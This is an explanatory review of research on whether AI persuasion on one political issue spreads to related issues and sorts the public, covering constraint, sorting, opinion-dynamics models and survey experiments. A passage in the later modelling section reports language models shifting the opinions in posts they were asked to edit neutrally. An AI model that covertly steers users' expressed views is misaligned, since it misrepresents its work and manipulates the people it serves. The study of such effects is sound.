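# Whether AI persuasion on one issue spreads to related issues and drives polarisation

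## What it means for persuasion to spread, and what it means for a public to sort

Two different kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) software can change what people think about a political issue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT discuss political questions with people in writing, and can argue for a side. Ranking algorithms on social media choose which posts appear in a person's feed, and in what order. In many countries, a voter's view of taxes helps predict their view of immigration, and the party they support helps predict both. Changing someone's mind on one issue might therefore change their opinions on others, and if enough people's opinions shifted in certain patterns, the public could split into two camps that disagree about nearly everything.

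The concepts in this section predate chatbots. Most come from a long debate in political science about whether the American public is polarised, and much of that debate has been about what "polarised" means.

### The links in the claim

Written out in full, the worry contains five claims:

1. An AI system shifts people's opinions on some issue, A.
2. The same people then shift on another issue, B.
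3. The shifts differ between groups, so that (say) left-leaning users go one way and right-leaning users the other.
4. Across the population, opinions on A and B become more correlated.
5. The groups end up further apart on the issues, or more hostile to each other.

One of these changes doesn't necessarily cause the next. A chatbot could change its users' minds about rent control without affecting their other opinions. Opinions on issues A and B can also become more correlated even if nobody changes their mind about B.

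Suppose a chatbot talks with a tenant about rent control, and a survey afterwards asks about both rent control and the minimum wage. Rent control is the *target issue*, the subject of the persuasive message, conversation or feed. The minimum wage is a *non-target issue*, one that researchers measure but the persuasion doesn't cover. If the conversation makes the tenant more supportive of a higher minimum wage, that is *spillover*, a change on a non-target issue caused by persuasion on the target issue. The *spillover ratio* is the average effect on non-target issues divided by the average effect on the target issue. A conversation that moves people 10 points on rent control and 2 points on the minimum wage has a ratio of 0.2.

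Surveys use different scales, so researchers usually convert effects into *standard deviations* (SD), a measure of how far answers typically fall from the average. Men's heights have an SD of about 7 centimetres, so 0.1 SD of height is about 7 millimetres. On a 0–100 opinion scale with an SD of 25 points, 0.1 SD is 2.5 points.

### Static and dynamic constraint

How much spillover to expect depends on what holds a person's opinions together. The standard vocabulary for this comes from *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, an essay on ordinary voters and political elites. In it, Converse (1964) called whatever binds a set of opinions into a system "constraint", and gave the word two meanings.

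*Static constraint* is how well one opinion predicts another across people at one moment. In Converse's example, a person who opposes expanding Social Security, the American public pension, is probably a conservative and probably also opposes nationalising industries, federal aid to education and steeply progressive income tax. The usual measure is the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when one opinion does not help predict the other.

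*Dynamic constraint* is the tendency of a change in one of a person's opinions to change a related one. For example, someone who gives up meat for the animals' sake might stop buying leather a month later for the same reason.

Converse's account of where constraint comes from gives good reason to doubt that static constraint implies dynamic constraint, meaning that if two opinions go together, changing one will change the other. A little constraint is logical. Nobody can consistently want higher government spending, lower government revenue and a healthier budget balance, although people notice the contradiction only when they think about all three at once. Far more constraint, Converse argued, is social. A tiny number of people assemble opinions into packages, and everyone else receives each package as a natural whole. The contents can surprise an outsider. Someone who knew only the Amish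 would not expect the Shakers, an American sect that also lived apart from the world in plain dress, to have prized technical progress and built a prototype of the washing machine.

People who get their opinions this way learn which positions go together, but may never learn why. Take a voter who supports gun rights and low taxes because their party supports both. The two opinions are correlated, but the voter has no reason that connects them. If a chatbot argues this voter out of the position on guns, it hasn't given them a reason to reconsider taxes. On the same account, a chatbot might create a connection by explaining why the two positions belong together, or merely by mentioning what else people on that side believe.

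Persuasion on one issue may also change a person's feelings about a party or politician. Converse gave the example of a voter whose party reverses its position on an issue the voter cares about. The voter can restore consistency by adopting the party's new position or by thinking less of the party. A survey that asks only about policies will miss the second kind of change.

Spillover is an effect that an experiment can observe, and dynamic constraint is one possible explanation of it. A conversation about rent control that touches on low pay could change people's minds about the minimum wage directly, rather than through their opinion of rent control. Coppock and Green (2022) use a causal diagram in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* to work out what each experimental result would imply. They conclude that a change in opinion on the target issue alone counts against dynamic constraint,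 while a change on both issues could occur with or without it.

### Sorting and the kinds of polarisation

Constraint in the dynamic sense concerns what happens inside one person, while *sorting* is a rise, across a population, in the correlation between opinions on different issues or between opinions and party. Baldassarri and Gelman (2008), in *Partisans without Constraint*, give a toy case. Half of a population prefers green and half yellow; half prefers circles and half triangles. If the two tastes are unrelated, a quarter of the people fall into each of the four combinations. If the tastes line up perfectly, half the people want a green circle and the other half a yellow triangle. A pollster who asked about colour and shape separately could not tell these two populations apart, because both would split 50–50 on each question.

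The same thing happens with opinions on a scale. Suppose people have opinions on four issues, each with an SD of 1, and each person's overall score is the average of the four. If the issues are uncorrelated, the SD of the overall score is 0.5, because a person's left-wing and right-wing answers tend to cancel. It rises to 1 if the issues are perfectly correlated, so more people are extreme overall even though the spread of opinion on each issue is unchanged.

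Baldassarri and Gelman distinguish the correlation between issues ("issue alignment") from the correlation between issues and party ("issue partisanship"). In *Political Polarization in the American Public*, Fiorina and Abrams (2008) call a rise in issue partisanship "party sorting". The distinction matters for questions about persuasion because sorting can increase without anyone changing their opinion on any issue. For example, an opponent of abortion who switches from the Democrats to the Republicans without changing any policy views makes the parties slightly more sorted.

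*Issue polarisation* is growing distance between people's positions on a single issue. An office has polarised in this sense if everyone used to want the thermostat near 21 degrees and now half the staff want 18 and half want 24. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a review of mathematical work on opinion change, describes one common measure, which is the standard deviation of the answers divided by half the length of the scale. It is 0 when everybody agrees, about 0.58 when answers are spread uniformly along the scale, and 1 when the public splits evenly between the two ends. Researchers disagree about what counts as polarisation between 0 and 1, because answers can be widely spread without forming two distinct clusters. A public that moves together to the far end of the scale has become more extreme but has not polarised, because nobody is further from anybody else.

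*Affective polarisation* is dislike of the other party's supporters. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), as Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States*. A voter who gives their own party 75 and the other party 30 has a gap of 45. People can have a large gap without holding extreme policy views. Iyengar and colleagues suggest that sorting can lead to hostility because, when nearly all Democrats are liberals and nearly all Republicans are conservatives, people meet fewer conflicting ideas within their own party and find it easier to generalise about the other. Mason (2015) argued that sorting can increase this social kind of polarisation more than it increases the extremity of people's positions.

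### Spillover without sorting, and sorting without spillover

A small calculation shows how much the two main questions differ. Suppose opinions on issues A and B each follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, where higher numbers are further to the right politically, and the correlation between them is 0.30. The covariance is the average product of people's distances from the mean on the two issues. Dividing it by both SDs gives the correlation, and since both SDs are 1, the covariance is also 0.30.

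Now suppose a chatbot moves everyone 0.1 SD to the right on A. The correlation stays at 0.30, because it depends only on how far people are from the average, and the average has moved with them. If the persuasion spills over completely, so that everyone also moves 0.1 SD to the right on B, the correlation is still 0.30. The spillover ratio is then 1, which is about as strong as anyone could expect, but the public is no more sorted than before.

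For the opposite case, let the chatbot move each person 0.1 SD on A toward the side that the person already holds on B. People to the right of centre on B move right on A, and people to the left of centre on B move left on A. Opinions on B don't change. Write $s$ for a person's side on B, +1 or −1. The new covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(A+0.1s,\;B)=0.30+0.1\times 0.80=0.38$$

where 0.80 is the average distance from the centre on a bell curve with an SD of 1 (exactly, $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.798$). The spread of opinion on A grows slightly, since the people moving right on A were already a bit to the right on average:

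$$\mathrm{Var}(A+0.1s)=1+2\times0.1\times0.30\times0.80+0.1^2\approx1.058$$

The new SD of A is then about 1.03, so the new correlation is $0.38/1.03\approx0.37$. This is nearly a quarter higher than before, although nobody's view on B changed. Spillover is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for sorting.

The table shows other patterns of movement, worked out in the same way. In every row, each person moves 0.1 SD on A.

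| How people move | Average change on A | Average change on B | SD of A afterwards | Correlation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone to the right on A | +0.1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Everyone to the right on A and, equally, on B | +0.1 | +0.1 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| On A, toward their own side on B | 0 | 0 | 1.03 | 0.37 |
| On A, away from their own side on B | 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| On A, further out on the side they already hold on A | 0 | 0 | 1.08 | 0.30 |
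| The same, and half as far in the same direction on B | 0 | 0 | 1.08 | 0.34 |

A chatbot that simply agreed with each user about A would move people further out on their own side, producing issue polarisation with practically no sorting. If there is also dynamic constraint, so that each person's opinion on B moves half as far as their opinion on A, the correlation rises to 0.34. This combination is the popular worry. Spillover does contribute to sorting here, but only because the chatbot was already pushing people in opposite directions.

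These sizes apply only if the software reaches everybody. If it moved just one person in ten toward their own side on B, the correlation would rise from 0.30 to about 0.31.

### What the evidence would have to measure

In four of those six patterns, the average change on A is zero. An experiment that reported only averages would find no persuasion, and its spillover ratio would be zero divided by zero. In *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data to understand individual belief change*, Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2025) define average change as the product of the share of people who change, how far they move, and the net direction. The same average can come from many people moving slightly, a few people moving a lot, or large movements that mostly cancel.

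To detect spillover, researchers need to randomly assign who receives a message about A, then ask both groups about B. Coppock and Green add that the change on A must be genuine, large enough for its consequences to be visible, and caused by something that bears only on A. If a message moves attitudes on A by 0.1 SD and the spillover ratio is 0.2, the effect on B is 0.02 SD, and detecting it takes about 25 times as many participants as detecting the effect on A. Chatbot conversations also wander, so somebody has to read the transcripts to check that B did not come up.

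Studies of sorting have to measure A and B in the same people. The experimenter can ask about B beforehand and report the effect on A separately for each side, or can compare the correlation between A and B in the treated group with that in the control group. Comparing correlations can require a large sample. A conventional 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 0.30 to 0.37 requires roughly 2,600 people in each group, compared with about 1,600 for a shift of 0.1 SD in the average. Field experiments on feeds can make such comparisons in ordinary life and add thermometer ratings, but a feed carries posts about many issues, so it is hard to call any of them non-target. Audits of assistants, in which researchers put the same questions to a chatbot while posing as different users, can show whether the software pushes people in different directions, but not whether people's views change.

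Repeated opinion surveys measure sorting directly because they record the correlations year by year, but they are poor evidence on spillover. Brandt and Morgan (2021) point out in *Between-person methods provide limited insight about within-person belief systems* that a survey taken at a single moment mixes differences between people with the links between each person's beliefs, and that the two cannot be separated afterwards. A rising correlation could also come from young voters replacing old ones or from people changing party.

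Two further kinds of evidence involve no human respondents. An *agent-based model* is a simulation in which many artificial individuals update their opinions by fixed rules. For example, each resident of a simulated village might move slightly closer each day to the views of a neighbour they met. The simulation can show what would happen if people followed those rules, but it needs to be checked for whether the modeller wrote a link between A and B into the rules or the link emerged from the interactions. A *simulated public* is a set of survey answers from a language model told to imitate many different people in turn, such as a 60-year-old farmer from Iowa and a nurse from Leeds. The correlations between its answers need to be checked against those of real people, because if the model gives every conservative character the full set of conservative views, its public is already sorted before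 any persuasion begins.

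## Models in which influence on one issue aligns opinions on others

Social scientists have built several simulations in which people who influence each other on one issue also come to hold matching opinions on others. In some, the modeller builds a link between the issues into how each simulated person thinks, while in others the link comes from the arguments people pass on or the people they interact with.

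### Links inside each person's head

Friedkin, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2016), in *Network science on belief system dynamics under logic constraints*, combined two older ideas. One is that people average their opinions with those of the people they listen to. The other is that people adjust their beliefs until the beliefs fit together. Each simulated person has a number between 0 and 1 for every statement under discussion, where 1 means certainty that the statement is true, 0 means certainty that it is false, and 0.5 means complete uncertainty. At every step, the numbers change according to

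$$X(k+1)=A\,W\,X(k)\,C^{T}+(I-A)\,X(0)$$

Here $X(k)$ is a table of everyone's beliefs at step $k$, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. $W$ lists how much weight each person gives to everyone's beliefs, including their own. $C$ contains the links between issues. Each row gives the shares that one belief takes from itself and from the others, and the shares add up to 1. The $T$ swaps the rows and columns of $C$ so that the multiplication works. $A$ contains each person's openness to influence, and $I-A$ is the weight each person keeps on their starting beliefs, $X(0)$. At each step, people average what they hear, adjust the result to fit the links, and then mix in some of their starting beliefs.

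The 2016 version can't describe a person on their own. It sets openness to one minus the weight that people give themselves, so somebody who listens only to themselves never changes. Parsegov, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2015), in *Novel Multidimensional Models of Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, worked out the underlying mathematics in a more general form that separates the two quantities. For one person with openness $a$, it reduces to

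$$x(k+1)=a\,C\,x(k)+(1-a)\,x(0)$$

For example, suppose a person has no attachment to earlier views ($a=1$) and starts with an opinion of 0.1 on both issue 1 and issue 2. At each step, their opinion on issue 2 becomes the average of its previous value and their opinion on issue 1. If a chatbot moves their opinion on issue 1 to 0.3 and keeps it there, their opinion on issue 2 goes from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.25 and 0.275, and approaches 0.3. Both opinions eventually rise by 0.2, so the spillover ratio is 1.

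The strength of the link does not affect that final ratio. If issue 2 took only 5 per cent of its value from issue 1 at each step, it would still end at 0.3, but it would need about 14 steps to get halfway. Spillover is complete because nothing pulls issue 2 back and the model allows unlimited time. For this type of model, *Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Belief System Dynamics under Logic Constraints* (2018) treats where a population settles separately from how long it takes to settle.

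Now let the person give half the weight to their starting view. Issue 2 settles where

$$x_2=0.5\,(0.5\times0.3+0.5\,x_2)+0.5\times0.1$$

which gives about 0.167. It has risen by 0.067 while issue 1 has risen by 0.2, so the spillover ratio is one third. If issue 2 takes a share $c$ of its value from issue 1, the general formula is $ac/(1-a(1-c))$. The table shows the ratio for a few combinations.

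| Weight on the starting view | Issue 2 takes 10% from issue 1 | Issue 2 takes 50% | Issue 2 takes 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The ratio also depends on when it is measured. Suppose the chatbot shifts the person's opinion on issue 1 only once, and the person's attachment to their starting view then halves the effect at every step. The effect on issue 1 goes 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.025, and the effect on issue 2 goes 0, 0.05, 0.038, 0.022. A survey straight after the conversation would show no spillover, while one three steps later would show a ratio of almost 0.9, although by then very little effect would remain on either issue.

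All of this concerns change within one person. To see what happens to the correlation across people, suppose there are many such people who don't talk to each other, each giving half the weight to their starting view. Their starting opinions on the two issues have equal spread and correlate at 0.30. Once their beliefs have settled, the links between the issues have raised the correlation to about 0.64, before any chatbot has said anything. If a chatbot then moves everybody by the same amount on issue 1, the average on issue 2 moves by a third as much and the correlation stays at 0.64.

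Friedkin and colleagues applied their model to American opinion on invading Iraq. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and that they were a real and present danger, which implied that a preemptive invasion would be just. In the simulation, people start out confident that the weapons exist, unsure about the danger and confident that an invasion would not be just. They agree on roughly those positions unless the three beliefs are linked, in which case they become confident of all three of Powell's claims, and would lose confidence in all three if somebody proved that there were no weapons. This matches the direction of the polls. But the researchers made the second and third beliefs depend entirely on the first, so they had assumed complete spillover from the start.

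A smaller simulation by Friedkin and colleagues better illustrates how packages of opinion might spread. Six policymakers discuss the same three statements. Three of them think that the case for war depends on the weapons, and the other three treat it as a separate matter. They all listen only to their colleagues, and five of them give 80 per cent of their attention to the sixth, who belongs to the first group. All six soon agree that the war is just, so the three in the second group have adopted the conclusion without accepting the link that produced it. Converse thought most voters pick up their opinions in much the same way.

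Links between issues can also make an opinion harder to change. Parsegov and colleagues simulated four people discussing whether they like fish in general and salmon in particular. One person, whose opinions never change, rates fish at 75 and salmon at −50. Another starts at 25 on both. If the topics are independent, this second person ends at 60 on fish and −19 on salmon. If each opinion draws partly on the other, they end at 39 on fish and 12 on salmon. The stubborn person's dislike of salmon limits how much the group comes to like fish, and liking fish keeps the second person from turning against salmon. So an experiment might find weak persuasion on a target issue because that issue has strong links to others.

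### Arguments that bear on more than one issue

*An Argument Communication Model of Polarization and Ideological Alignment* (Banisch and Olbrich, 2018) links issues through the arguments about them. Each of 1,000 simulated people believes or disbelieves each fact on a list. Six facts matter to each issue, three in favour and three against. A person's opinion on an issue is the number of favourable facts they believe minus the number of unfavourable ones, so it runs from −3 to +3. At each step, two people meet. If their opinions are close enough, one copies the other's belief about a randomly chosen fact.

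In this kind of model, some facts bear on both issues. The belief that "natural resources are finite" counts against coal and for wind power, so adopting it changes a person's opinion of both. Everyone evaluates a given fact in the same way, and opinions can align without anyone noticing that their own are inconsistent.

The facts that two issues share create a correlation between people's opinions on them before anybody has talked. People start with random beliefs, so the size of this initial correlation depends only on how many facts the issues share. It is +0.33 when two of the six facts count the same way on both issues, and −0.67 when four of the six count in opposite directions. Conversation then pushes opinions further apart in the direction of that correlation. Because people exchange facts mainly with others of similar opinion, supporters of coal hear more and more of the facts in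 its favour and fewer of those against it. When four facts count in opposite directions, the population splits into one camp that favours the first policy and opposes the second, and another that does the reverse.

Spillover in this model depends on which argument the persuader chooses. Suppose a chatbot raises support for issue 1 by changing one of the six beliefs that matter to it, chosen at random. If two of those beliefs also matter to issue 2, the average spillover ratio is one third. The ratio is 1 if the chatbot always picks one of those two, and 0 if it never does. This spillover is not dynamic constraint, because neither opinion changes the other.

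Banisch and Olbrich also tried a slightly more realistic case, with five arguments about nuclear power, coal and renewable energy. In one run, the population settled into 471 people who strongly supported renewables, 359 who strongly supported nuclear power and mildly supported coal, and 170 who supported coal and were neutral on the other two. Supporters of nuclear power and coal tended to end up closer to each other than to supporters of renewables, because the argument about finite resources counted against both. A different list of arguments could have brought different groups together. The model also leaves out group identity, and people in it accept a fact from anyone they are willing to talk to, even if they dislike its implications.

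### Attitudes as a network of switches

Identity has a place in the model that Brandt and Sleegers (2021), in *Evaluating Belief System Networks as a Theory of Political Belief System Dynamics*, proposed. They treat one person's belief system as a network in which attitudes and identities cause each other, and simulate it with an Ising model. Physicists use Ising models to describe magnets, whose atoms tend to point the same way as their neighbours. In the political version, each attitude is a switch that is either for (+1) or against (−1). In a common form of the model, the chance that attitude $i$ is "for" at its next update is

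$$P(x_i=+1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\left(h_i+\sum_j J_{ij}x_j\right)}}$$

where $J_{ij}$ is the strength of the link from attitude $j$ to attitude $i$, and $h_i$ is any outside push, such as a campaign message. The sum is simply the total pressure from the person's other attitudes.

Suppose attitude B has a link of strength 0.5 to attitude A and no other influences. When A is "against", B has a 27 per cent chance of being "for". If a chatbot switches A to "for" and it stays there, the chance rises to 73 per cent. Now suppose the person also identifies with a party that opposes B, and this identity has a link of strength 1 to B. The same switch on A then raises the chance of support for B from 5 per cent to only 27 per cent. Measured on the scale from −1 to +1, the spillover ratio falls from 0.46 to 0.22, although the link between A and B hasn't changed.

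Two people with the same link between two issues can show different amounts of spillover. For example, a person without a party may change both opinions, while a loyal partisan may change only one. Brandt and Sleegers found that their simulation could reproduce at least six known phenomena, including spillover, the effect of partisan cues, and cross-pressures, in which a person's commitments conflict. The theory is attractive because one mechanism produces so many patterns, but the simulation is weak evidence of spillover because it assumes from the start that attitudes cause each other.

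The strength of the links is also hard to measure, because ordinary surveys can't isolate the links within one person. *Mapping Individual Level Belief Systems* (2024) applies a newer method, the conceptual similarity task, which maps one individual's beliefs at a time. Networks estimated from a whole sample can still produce testable predictions. In *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt preregistered predictions about which attitudes would move, then ran experiments on people.

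### Overlapping topics and similar company

The models so far either describe one person or assume that somebody else's opinion pulls the listener toward it. Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence of polarized ideological opinions in multidimensional topic spaces*, assumed that like-minded people make each other more extreme. Each topic is a direction in space, and the angle $\delta$ between two directions represents how much the topics overlap. At 90 degrees the overlap, $\cos\delta$, is zero. With two topics, write $p_i$ for person $i$'s opinion on the first and $q_i$ for their opinion on the second. The first opinion changes at the rate

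$$\frac{dp_i}{dt}=K\sum_{j\in N_i}\tanh\bigl(\alpha\,(p_j+q_j\cos\delta)\bigr)-p_i$$

The last term makes opinions fade toward neutral when nothing sustains them. The sum adds a push from each person in $N_i$, the group the person is in contact with at that moment. $K$ is the strength of social influence, and $\alpha$ is how controversial the topics are. The function tanh limits each push, so an extremist can't have unlimited influence. People with similar opinions are more likely to come into contact.

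The alignment comes from the inner bracket, where a neighbour's opinions on the two topics either add up or partly cancel. With an angle of 45 degrees and $\alpha=3$, a neighbour who is mildly in favour of both topics, at 0.2 on each, pushes the listener's opinion on the first topic upward about four times as hard as a neighbour at 0.2 on the first and −0.2 on the second. Groups whose members hold consistent opinions across the two topics therefore reinforce those opinions faster than groups whose members hold mixed ones.

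Baumann and colleagues simulated 1,000 people and found three outcomes. When the topics were uncontroversial, everyone drifted to neutral. When the topics were controversial but didn't overlap, opinion split on each separately, leaving four groups and a correlation of 0.02 between opinions on the two topics. When controversial topics overlapped, represented by a 45-degree angle between them, the mixed groups disappeared and the correlation was close to 1.

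In *Why do liberals drink lattes?*, DellaPosta, Shi and Macy (2015) asked how political views could become linked to matters that have little to do with politics. In their simulations, people interact with and influence others like themselves, which greatly amplifies tiny initial connections between lifestyle and ideology. This produces a population of "latte liberals" and "bird-hunting conservatives".

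A toy model, simpler than theirs, shows how a small initial difference can grow. Suppose 52 per cent of liberals and 48 per cent of conservatives like lattes. In each round, everyone looks at three random people from their own side and adopts the majority's taste. The liberal share rises to 53 per cent, then 54.5, then 57, and reaches 90 per cent after eight rounds and 99.8 per cent after ten. The conservative share falls just as fast. The population ends up almost perfectly sorted, even though nobody has a reason to connect coffee and politics and changing one person's taste in coffee wouldn't change their vote.

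The amplification happens because people follow a majority. If they copied one random person from their own side instead, the liberal share would stay at 52 per cent on average. If both sides started at 50 per cent, chance would determine each side's eventual preference, so the two sides would end up liking the same coffee in about half of the runs. DellaPosta and colleagues were concerned about the runs in which the two sides diverged. In a 2015 post for LSE USAPP, a blog on American politics, they argued that when arbitrary tastes become symbols of serious conflicts, opposing sides lose the common ground that makes compromise possible.

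The link between liberal politics and lattes may not be arbitrary. According to Political Science Now's *The Real Reason Liberals Drink Lattes*, later researchers found that attitudes to globalisation best explained it, because conservatives tended to avoid foreign-sounding products. If so, coffee and politics overlap slightly, as two topics might in Baumann and colleagues' model.

### Software that selects posts or rewrites them

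Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, added a recommender, such as the algorithm behind a social media feed, to a multi-topic version of Friedkin's model. Users and content creators each have an opinion on every topic. Users influence their contacts, creators influence the users who see their posts, and creators gradually adapt to their audience. A recommender that only gives each user the closest match to their current opinions makes creators cluster. One that also uses the user's social network produces fewer clusters, but its recommendations match users less closely.

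A recommender that matches users to creators on several issues at once can align users' opinions even when the issues are not linked. Consider a user at 0.8 on issue 1 and 0.1 on issue 2, on a scale from −1 to 1. The only two creators are at 0.8 on both issues and −0.8 on both. The recommender picks the first because it is the closer match. If the user takes a tenth of their new opinion on each issue from this creator, issue 1 stays at 0.8 while issue 2 rises from 0.1 to 0.17. Agreement on issue 1 has led the user towards the creator's view on issue 2. This effect requires creators whose own opinions are already aligned across issues. If other creators combined 0.8 on issue 1 with moderate views on issue 2, the recommender would choose one of them and the effect would mostly disappear.

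Schüepp and colleagues measure clustering rather than this kind of alignment, comparing how close users are to their own cluster with how close they are to the next one. Their measure would be high both for four tight groups in the four corners of a two-issue map, where the issues are uncorrelated, and for two tight groups in opposite corners, where the issues are perfectly correlated. A recommender can therefore produce strong clusters without making the public's opinions on different issues any more aligned.

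Most work on recommenders follows a single issue, so it can show polarisation but not sorting. Even on one issue, the outcome depends on users' starting opinions and how the recommender chooses content. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System and Users' Opinions* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) simulates a recommender that learns from what users like and how long they watch. Populations that started mostly neutral were the most likely to polarise, while those already polarised didn't become more so. Recommending viral posts reduced polarisation because everybody then saw some of the same content. *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) compares recommenders that match posts to a user's opinions with recommenders that suggest accounts followed by similar people. The first kind separated users into like-minded networks before their opinions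 moved apart, which delayed polarisation but eventually made it more intense. With the second kind, opinions typically moved apart before the networks separated.

AI can also alter the opinions people express to each other when it helps them write. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the original meaning. The models still shifted the opinions expressed. When improving posts, Google's Gemma 3 pushed them toward the "in favour" side on every topic except atheism. A model's stance when asked directly only imperfectly predicted how it would edit. On atheism, the models expressed favourable opinions but tended to edit posts in the opposite direction.

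To see what such editing might do to a population, the researchers changed one part of the Friedkin model. People respond to the edited version of what their contacts believe:

$$x_i(t+1)=(1-a_i)\,x_i(0)+a_i\sum_j W_{ij}\,f(x_j(t)),\qquad f(x)=m\,x+(1-m)\,\nu$$

The editing function $f$ moves every opinion part of the way toward $\nu$, the position that the AI leaves unchanged. It works like an "invisible neighbor" who influences everyone but whose own opinion never changes.

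Suppose everybody starts at 0.5, the AI's position is 0.8, and each edit closes a tenth of the gap, so a post at 0.5 comes out at 0.53. People respond to the edited posts and write slightly shifted posts of their own, which the AI edits too. If people give a fifth of the weight to their starting view, the population eventually settles at about 0.59, a total shift almost three times as large as the first edit. If they give half the weight to their starting view, they settle at 0.527, a total shift slightly smaller than the first edit. With this editing strength, the total shift exceeds the first edit only if people give less than about 47 per cent of the weight to their starting view.

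Tsirtsis and colleagues model one opinion at a time, so their results don't directly address spillover. Extending the calculation to two issues suggests that applying the same edit to everyone's posts wouldn't increase sorting. If an AI moves every post about guns a tenth of the way towards its own position, and does the same for abortion, the correlation between the opinions expressed in the posts doesn't change. Increasing sorting would require edits that differ between users, which is technically easy. When the researchers added ideological viewpoints to the instructions, the biases shifted accordingly, and the bias in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed as the viewpoint became more conservative. An assistant that adapted to each user's politics through their feedback might do something similar without such instructions.

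### What changes with the assumptions

In models that rely on a connection between issues, removing it removes most of the alignment, but the connection can be indirect. Baumann and colleagues simulated three controversial topics. When none of them overlapped, the correlations were between 0.11 and 0.17. When the third topic overlapped with both of the others, the correlation between the first two rose to nearly 1, even though those two still didn't overlap with each other. Opinions on vaccination and gun laws might similarly line up because both topics overlap with trust in government. A survey that covered only vaccines and guns would show the correlation but not its cause.

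The models are much less reliable on the size of the alignment. Baumann and colleagues' simulated public tends to be either unsorted or almost perfectly sorted, and at a certain level of controversy even a tiny overlap between issues can tip it from the first state to the second. Real opinions are less neatly sorted. In 67 questions from the 2016 American National Election Studies, a large academic survey, the same researchers found examples of all three of their outcomes, but the pair they chose to illustrate alignment had a correlation of 0.44. One likely reason for the difference is that their simulated people have no lasting attachment to their starting views. In Friedkin's model, leaving out this attachment makes spillover complete, however weak the link between issues. Anybody using these models to forecast a chatbot's effect would need to know how attached people are to their opinions,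 which would probably matter more than the exact strength of the links.

The models also seem to disagree about whether more contact between people reduces polarisation. In Banisch and Olbrich's simulation with the four opposed facts, two camps form when people exchange arguments only with those who differ from them by at most two points on the seven-point scale. If the limit is three points, the population reaches a moderate consensus instead. In another version, with two shared facts and a looser limit, the population had clearly split after 500 steps, so a run stopped then would have shown polarisation. By step 3,000 it had come back together, because people in the middle kept carrying arguments from one side to the other.

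Baumann and colleagues found that more contact makes alignment easier. In a simplified version of their model, consensus breaks down once controversy passes

$$\alpha_c=\frac{1}{2Km\langle a\rangle\,(1+\cos\delta)}$$

where $m$ is the number of people that somebody contacts when active and $\langle a\rangle$ is how often people are active on average. Doubling the amount of contact halves the controversy required. The two results are compatible, since Banisch and Olbrich varied how different people could be and still exchange arguments, while this formula concerns how often people hear from others who mostly agree with them. When Baumann and colleagues removed the preference for similar company, opinions still became extreme, but the population no longer split into opposing camps. So the claim that social media increases contact doesn't predict either outcome until somebody specifies who is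 in contact with whom.

These simulations all keep the links between issues fixed while opinions change, whether those links are the shares in $C$, the meaning of each fact or the angles between topics. But a chatbot could change a link without changing either opinion, by explaining to a user why two of their positions do or don't belong together. Friedkin and colleagues also point out that their model omits the ways people may protect themselves from constant pressure to revise their beliefs, by becoming less open, listening to different people or retreating to sources that confirm what they already think.

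## Survey experiments on whether changing one opinion changes others

In those simulations, opinions on different issues line up because the modeller built in a mechanism that links them. To test whether changing one opinion changes others in real people, researchers try to change a randomly chosen group's opinion on one issue, then ask all participants about other issues. They have mostly used newspaper articles, charts and reworded survey questions. Most studies found clear effects on the target issue and little or no effect on other issues, though a few found small effects on closely related ones.

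### What a change on one issue can rule out

Big political events make poor tests of dynamic constraint because they can change several opinions separately. The attacks of September 11, 2001, for example, could have made Americans more worried about both immigration and defence without either opinion affecting the other. Coppock and Green instead start with randomly assigned information that bears on only one issue. Their causal diagram has four parts: the information about issue A, a person's attitude on A, the same person's attitude on B, and a belief system that nobody can observe directly. The belief system might be a complete ideology or something as narrow as a concern for small businesses.

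Six arrows can connect these parts:

- from the information to the belief system
- from the information to attitude A
- from the information to attitude B
- from the belief system to attitude A
- from the belief system to attitude B
- from attitude A to attitude B

Coppock and Green assume that the belief system affects either both attitudes or neither, so the two arrows leaving it count as one yes-or-no choice. That leaves five such choices in total and $2^5=32$ possible diagrams. They also assume that nothing inside the person affects who gets the information, and that attitudes don't affect the belief system.

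They call attitudes dynamically constrained if the information changes them by way of the belief system. For example, an article about waste on the railways might make a reader trust government less, and this distrust might then change the reader's views on both railways and hospitals. If that happens, both attitudes have to move, so a change on railways alone means that this route isn't operating. A change on both is ambiguous, because the article might have persuaded the reader about hospitals directly. Coppock and Green's *Supplementary Materials* (2020) sort the 32 diagrams by the result that each would produce:

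| What the information changes | Diagrams that fit | Of these, with dynamic constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude A only | 3 | 0 |
| Attitude B only | 6 | 0 |
| Both attitudes | 17 | 8 |
| Neither attitude | 6 | 0 |

The 8 out of 17 is a count of diagrams, so it doesn't mean that a change on both issues is evidence of dynamic constraint 47 per cent of the time.

Oddly, the direct arrow from attitude A to attitude B doesn't count as dynamic constraint, even though changing your mind about B because you changed your mind about A seems like a clear example of it. The supplementary materials address this by letting attitude A alter the belief system, which can then alter attitude B. This brings the number of diagrams to 256, but the conclusion is still that if only attitude A changes, no diagram with dynamic constraint fits.

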